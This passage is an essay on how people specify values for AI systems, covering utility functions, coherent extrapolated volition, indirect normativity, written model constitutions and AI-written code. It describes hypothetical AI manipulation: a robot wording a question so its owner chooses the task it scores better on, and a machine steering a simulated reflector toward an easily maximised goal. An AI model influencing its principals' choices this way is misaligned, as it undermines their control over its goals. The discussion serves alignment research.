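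But the utilities also depended on how Buchanan and Foster presented the options. When A and B were identical investments, several models almost always picked the same letter. Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two often changed the odds between those two, which can't happen under the Boltzmann formula if the utilities stay the same. Usually the order stayed the same and only the strength of the preference changed, so the effect matters most when two options are close in utility. People's preferences between similar bets also depended on the form of the question.

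Buchanan and Foster then trained one model to have a particular attitude to risk. They trained it once with a target for *a* close to zero and once with a target of 0.0045, and its choices closely matched the target both times. This is useful for an investor who knows how much risk she wants to take. It also shows that training a model to choose in a certain way can produce a close fit, whether or not the model cares about money.

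### Choosing and caring

The utility functions fitted to language models predicted further answers to the same kind of question, as they were designed to, but in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment they didn't predict effort. So a utility function can fit an agent's choices very well without revealing a motive, if a motive is something that leads the agent to work for what it ranks highly.

This finding about models doesn't show that the same is true of people. Training teaches a language model both to answer questions about outcomes and to write essays, but it doesn't necessarily connect the two. People often work harder for things they say they want. For example, someone who ranks a concert above dinner will usually save up for the ticket. But people's answers to hypothetical questions don't always match what they would do, either.

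Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people because it doesn't depend on what kind of agent is acting. We could test Maria's ranking by seeing whether she crosses the city in the rain for a concert. If she does, that is better evidence of what she cares about than a hundred more answers about hypothetical Fridays. But it is evidence only if we assume that people go to trouble for things they want and not for things they dread.

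## What is left for people to do in specifying values and writing the software?

A machine can't work out what Maria cares about from her behaviour alone, because somebody has to tell it how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Supplying those assumptions is only part of the work. Suppose Maria wants a robot to run her household and look after her daughter, and she wants its goal to be a utility function. Someone then has to do at least six things:

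| Task | What it involves for Maria's robot |
|---|---|
| Choosing the domain | Deciding whether the robot scores camera pictures or how the girl actually is |
| Stating or teaching values | Saying how much a tidy kitchen matters compared with an hour of play, or letting the robot learn this |
| Settling conflicts | Deciding what to do when Maria wants her daughter to be safe and also free to climb trees |
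| Deciding whose values count | Deciding whether the daughter and the neighbours get a say |
| Writing the program | Turning all of this into code that runs |
| Checking it | Finding out whether the robot does what Maria meant, including in situations nobody has tried |

If the daughter and the neighbours do get a say, someone has to combine their preferences with Maria's. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet four conditions together: it handles every combination of rankings, respects every unanimous preference, ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and doesn't let one person's preferences always decide the group ranking.

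Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that the preferences of each person and of the group satisfy the four axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues from impossibility results in ethics against giving a powerful AI system a utility function. Arrow's theorem alone doesn't rule out a weighted sum, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone, and a weighted sum also uses how strongly people prefer things. But preferences alone don't show how the daughter's scale compares with Maria's, so somebody has to decide that too.

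### Does anyone have to list the outcomes?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody can specify a complete utility function, because the things people care about interact and produce more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot that writes 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers.

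But we can specify a function without listing its inputs. "Score 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss" covers every possible game of chess. A program of a few lines that counts words gives a number to each of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers, and to infinitely many longer answers. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* treats a person's morality the same way, as a compact specification instead of a list of outputs, and compares it to a program that writes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ 1s before it stops.

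Heylighen's figures apply to finding the best outcome by checking every one, not to defining the score or calculating it for a single outcome. Chess programs can't check every possible game either, but they beat every human player by looking some way ahead and estimating how good each position is. Heylighen discusses such shortcuts and points out that they need a way to judge whether a step leads in the right direction. This is another function to specify, and it doesn't require a list of outcomes either.

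Chess has a short scoring rule because its inventors gave it one, but nothing guarantees that human values have one. There are 2^(10²⁰⁰⁰) ways to grade each of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers as good or bad, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so almost none of these gradings has a program that short. People's judgements are unlikely to lack patterns as most of these gradings do, since finite brains produce them. A description of someone's brain, with a procedure for asking it questions, would be a finite but enormous specification of her judgements.

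Heylighen has better arguments that don't depend on counting. Someone who listed 24 criteria for buying a product would still have to put a number on its elegance and decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. She might also find that she can't combine the criteria just by adding their scores. And most of her values are implicit, so she doesn't know that she relies on them, just as King Midas didn't think to mention that he wanted to go on eating. These arguments show why nobody could write out a utility function in full, but not that it can't exist or that people couldn't specify it in some other way.

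### Writing the values down

Designers who write Maria's values down directly do all the work except the calculation. They choose the domain, list what matters, decide how to measure each item and combine the measurements, and program the result. This approach suits decisions with few options and measurable criteria, such as cost, weight and energy use. Heylighen says that even for these decisions, the software rarely does better than an experienced person would.

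The main objection is that the designers will leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagines that human motivation has 245 components and that designers transfer rough versions of ten to a machine. The machine would then give no weight to the other 235. If Maria's robot scored plans only by how tidy and quiet they left the house, its best plan might be to send her daughter to live with her grandparents. The designers could add points for having the girl at home, but they can fix only the omissions that somebody has noticed.

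Yudkowsky also objects that short lists of moral principles make sense only to a human listener. People interpret "prevent harm" using shared emotions, which help them judge what counts as harm and what would be absurd. A program written from scratch has no such background. He adds that the designers might be wrong about the principles, and that people who propose such lists rarely include a way to recover from that mistake.

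Designers could instead let the machine learn values as it develops, much as children do. The designers would then have to choose the teacher and the lessons. They would also face a new problem, because a machine that expects to receive new values may have a reason to influence which ones it gets. Armstrong (2015) examines this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*.

Suppose Maria's robot will ask her whether to spend the week cooking or cleaning, and will then score itself on whichever she picks. It expects to score 9 at cooking and 6 at cleaning, so it gains by wording the question to make cooking sound better. If the designers add 3 points when she picks cleaning, the robot expects 9 either way and has no reason to influence her. Armstrong presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. But in this example the designers have to add the right number of points, because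 adding 4 would make the robot push for cleaning.

### Combining partial preferences

The philosopher and mathematician Stuart Armstrong later proposed a way to build a utility function from the many small judgements people make. Maria's thought that she would like some sushi counts as a basic preference, and so does her thought that a colleague behaved foolishly. The proposal also includes preferences about preferences, such as a wish to care less about money.

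The method discards judgements that people make only in unreasonable situations, such as those made under the influence of drugs. It weights each remaining preference by how strongly the person holds it. Preferences about preferences then raise or lower those weights, and strong ones can change how the preferences are combined.

Most preferences are added together. Those about what kind of person to be go into a "smooth minimum", which depends mainly on whichever score is lowest. One version takes −ln(e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ) for two scores a and b. Suppose Maria wants to be generous and also honest, and compares two ways of life:

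| How the scores combine | Generosity 10, honesty 1 | Generosity 5, honesty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 |
| Smooth minimum | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Sum, with 10 added to every honesty score | 21 | 20 |
| Smooth minimum, with 10 added to every honesty score | 9.7 | 5.0 |

The sum ranks the first life higher, while the smooth minimum, which penalises a very low score on either value, ranks the second higher. But adding 10 to every honesty score reverses the smooth minimum's ranking. Someone therefore has to decide where zero lies on each scale before using it, and Armstrong suggests basing that decision on what the person regards as the status quo.

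People still have to decide which situations are reasonable, how to measure intensity and which preferences go into which group. Armstrong calls some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary" and aims for an adequate result instead of the best one. He compares his design to a racing car that starts with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and says a machine then improves the car. He also worries that the method could turn into a series of patches that ends only when he can't think of any more.

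A more basic objection is that the method assumes people's own standards are the right ones for correcting their preferences. Someone who is cruel and proud of it would get a utility function that keeps both the cruelty and the pride. Armstrong would give less weight to some preferences about preferences, such as confident ones based on ignorance, but someone would then have to identify which ones are based on ignorance.

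Preferences formed in familiar situations may also not cover new ones. Armstrong has since worked on what he calls concept extrapolation. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) describes this as extending a machine's concepts sensibly when circumstances change. For instance, a machine that can recognise hot dogs might encounter an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. The episode also discusses whether there is only one sensible way to extend a concept.

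### Asking what people would want

If a friend asks you for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you might bring the lemonade because she would have asked for it if she had known what you know. This example comes from *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Indirect specification applies the same idea to a machine's goals. Designers describe a procedure for finding out what people would value under better conditions, and the machine uses it to work out the answer.

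Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine models each person's mind and predicts what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. It also predicts how people would influence one another as they developed. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow. The killing isn't part of Fred's extrapolated volition, because it would horrify him once his hatred had faded.

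The machine then looks for wishes that many people's extrapolated selves share. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions become too chaotic, it asks a programmer or shuts itself down.

The designers have to supply the first procedure for working out what people would want, which Yudkowsky (2004) calls the initial dynamic in *Collective Volition*, a message to a mailing list. This procedure doesn't uncover a utility function that people already have, and he denies that humans run on expected utility at all. The procedure may later replace itself with one that people would prefer, but he acknowledges that different starting procedures could settle on different final ones.

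The designers also have to define what counts as thinking better. Arbital warns that a person might change their mind because of a good argument, but also because of a rotating pattern of pixels that in effect hacks the brain. A machine can't exclude such patterns just by predicting what changes people's minds. Someone has to say which changes are improvements, and people who disagree about values may disagree about that too.

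### One person with centuries to think

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to make this kind of goal mathematically precise. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes the proposal in two steps. First, designers make a mathematical model of one human brain. Then they specify an environment in which this simulated person spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The machine's utility function is whatever function the person finally produces.

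One can define the goal without running the simulation, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines an exact number that no computer could calculate. The hope is that a capable machine could predict roughly what the person would say. Christiano claims only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

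*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mainly objects that the technical choices conceal choices about values. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at thinking, so designers might leave it out of the model. But knowing what hunger feels like may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. The designers must also decide whose brain to model and how long to run the simulation. People have thousands of years of practice at arguing about right and wrong, but nobody has useful intuitions about whether a simulated philosopher needs 200 years or 2,000.

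These choices would matter less if almost everyone who reflected for long enough reached the same conclusions. The blog post says this is possible but too uncertain to rely on when the future is at stake. If the simulation produced a utility function that was only nearly right, a machine that maximised it could still act very differently from what the right function would recommend. The machine must also have no influence over the simulated person, or it could lead them to a utility function that is easy to maximise.

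The AI researcher Tamsin Leake divides the problem differently. One group builds an AI whose only goal is to run a particular program, the goal-program, without altering it. Another writes the goal-program so that running it leads to good outcomes. For instance, the program might contain simulated people who evaluate possible futures. Programmers could test many of its parts separately, as they do with other software.

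In a later version, the machine estimates how a trusted person would have replied if she had received a different message. Her reply can include a message for another imagined session, so many short sessions can add up to a long period of reflection. The final reply defines the goal. People still have to choose the trusted person, the opening question and the rules for passing messages between sessions.

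Critics point out that nobody can yet simulate a particular person's brain, and that there is no accepted way to build an AI that is sure to pursue the goal a program outputs. The reflection might also never end, or might end in something other than a utility function.

### Written standards

The companies behind today's chatbots take a less mathematical approach and describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude mostly explains reasons and leaves room for judgement, but it also includes a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

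Once people have written the standard, they train the model to follow it, often using other models to rate its answers. Testers then try to make the model misbehave, and the developers revise the training or the standard. A program may still maximise a score during training, but the score rates the model's answers, so nobody has to write a formula for how good the world is.

The text leaves a lot to interpretation, which would have been a fatal weakness in 2004. Language models have since learned from a huge amount of human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb people's implicit values from it. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add something like "wrong". This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that only humans would understand a list of principles.

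A model can correctly identify what people consider harmful without avoiding harm, just as its ranking of outcomes can fail to predict how hard it works to achieve them. Heylighen thinks there is no chance that a language model would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible suggestion. This argument is weaker for situations that people have rarely written about, and for models trained to complete long tasks, because that training rewards results as well as plausible text. Heylighen also accepts that users can get around a model's safeguards.

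Companies also write these documents largely on their own authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and that the standards for each system should fit its role in society. Maria, her daughter and the neighbours might disagree about religion and tidiness but still agree that a childminder should watch the child, report accidents and not read the family's letters. They could agree on this without putting their values on a common scale. Under this proposal, different systems would follow different norms, instead of one powerful system serving humanity's combined preferences.

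People still have to make most of the decisions about values. They have to define the role, choose who takes part, reach an agreement and change it when it stops working. The main difficulty is that those with more power may get the norms they want, while children or people in other countries may have no say. It is also harder to agree on norms for a general-purpose assistant than for a childminder, because nobody has had such an assistant before. And a norm can leave the original conflict unresolved. For example, "keep the child safe" doesn't specify how high she may climb.

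### Who writes the program?

Machines already do much of the programming. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company added to its shared software in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic measured both figures itself, and it sells Claude.

These figures also don't measure how many of the decisions Claude made. An engineer who describes a feature in a paragraph and gets back a thousand lines of code may still have made every decision that matters to the feature's users.

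An existing program can serve as the specification for a port, which is a new version of that program for another language or kind of computer. When Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in July 2026, the existing Bun already showed what the new version had to do. Anyone unsure how a port should handle a particular input can run the old version and compare. Whether a person or an AI writes the new code, the earlier programmers have already made most of the decisions.

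No existing program computes Maria's values, so a new utility function can't be checked against one. She could describe 200 situations, say which outcome she prefers in each, and have a machine write a utility function that matches all 200 choices. But many functions would match those choices and rank the outcomes of a 201st situation differently from one another, so the machine would have to ask her again.

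A machine can make better use of a person's time by asking her about cases where the candidate functions disagree. If there are 1,000 candidates and each answer eliminates half of those that remain, ten questions are enough to find the one that fits her answers. This doesn't help if all 1,000 leave out the same thing. So as machines take over the writing, more of the human work is choosing the test cases and noticing what is missing from them.

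### Can people delegate the deciding too?

A machine that permanently followed our present values would preserve our mistakes as well. In an Arbital example, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on buses is within living memory, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations.

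Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good a person would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. It argues that people can also leave understanding decision theory to AI, which would then help work out how to choose as well as what to value.

Designers can't just tell a machine to do what is right. According to Arbital, they have to give it a question it can compute, and somebody has to choose that question. A language model can answer a question about what is right, but its answer depends on the texts and training its developers chose. If the developers ask a second model to choose the procedure, they still have to choose that model.

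*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls this kicking the can down the road, since philosophers disagree about the methods of ethics as well as its conclusions. That seems too dismissive, because people who disagree about whether a defendant is guilty can often agree on what makes a trial fair, and a method that many people accept would be progress. The analogy is weaker for a simulated century of reflection, because people have long experience of trials and no experience of simulated reflection.

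Someone also has to decide whether to accept the result. Yudkowsky thinks that between friends, Fred's disagreement should be final once he has heard the argument. He is less sure that a powerful machine should grant a dangerous wish just because Fred insists on it after a warning. Armstrong notes that people are often contrarian and might reject any summary of their values, however accurate. He also thinks that, in the right circumstances, people can be persuaded to endorse almost anything. So neither Maria's approval nor her refusal proves whether the machine is right about her.

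Accepting a bad proposal is usually worse than rejecting a good one. Maria can reconsider a rejected proposal next year, but if she accepts a bad one and the machine acts on it without letting her change her mind, she may never get another chance. She could let machines draft her utility function, find its contradictions and predict what she would think after more reflection, while keeping the power to refuse or reverse the result. That power helps little if refusing is dangerous too, as it might be if her daughter were ill and the robot had to act before Maria could answer.
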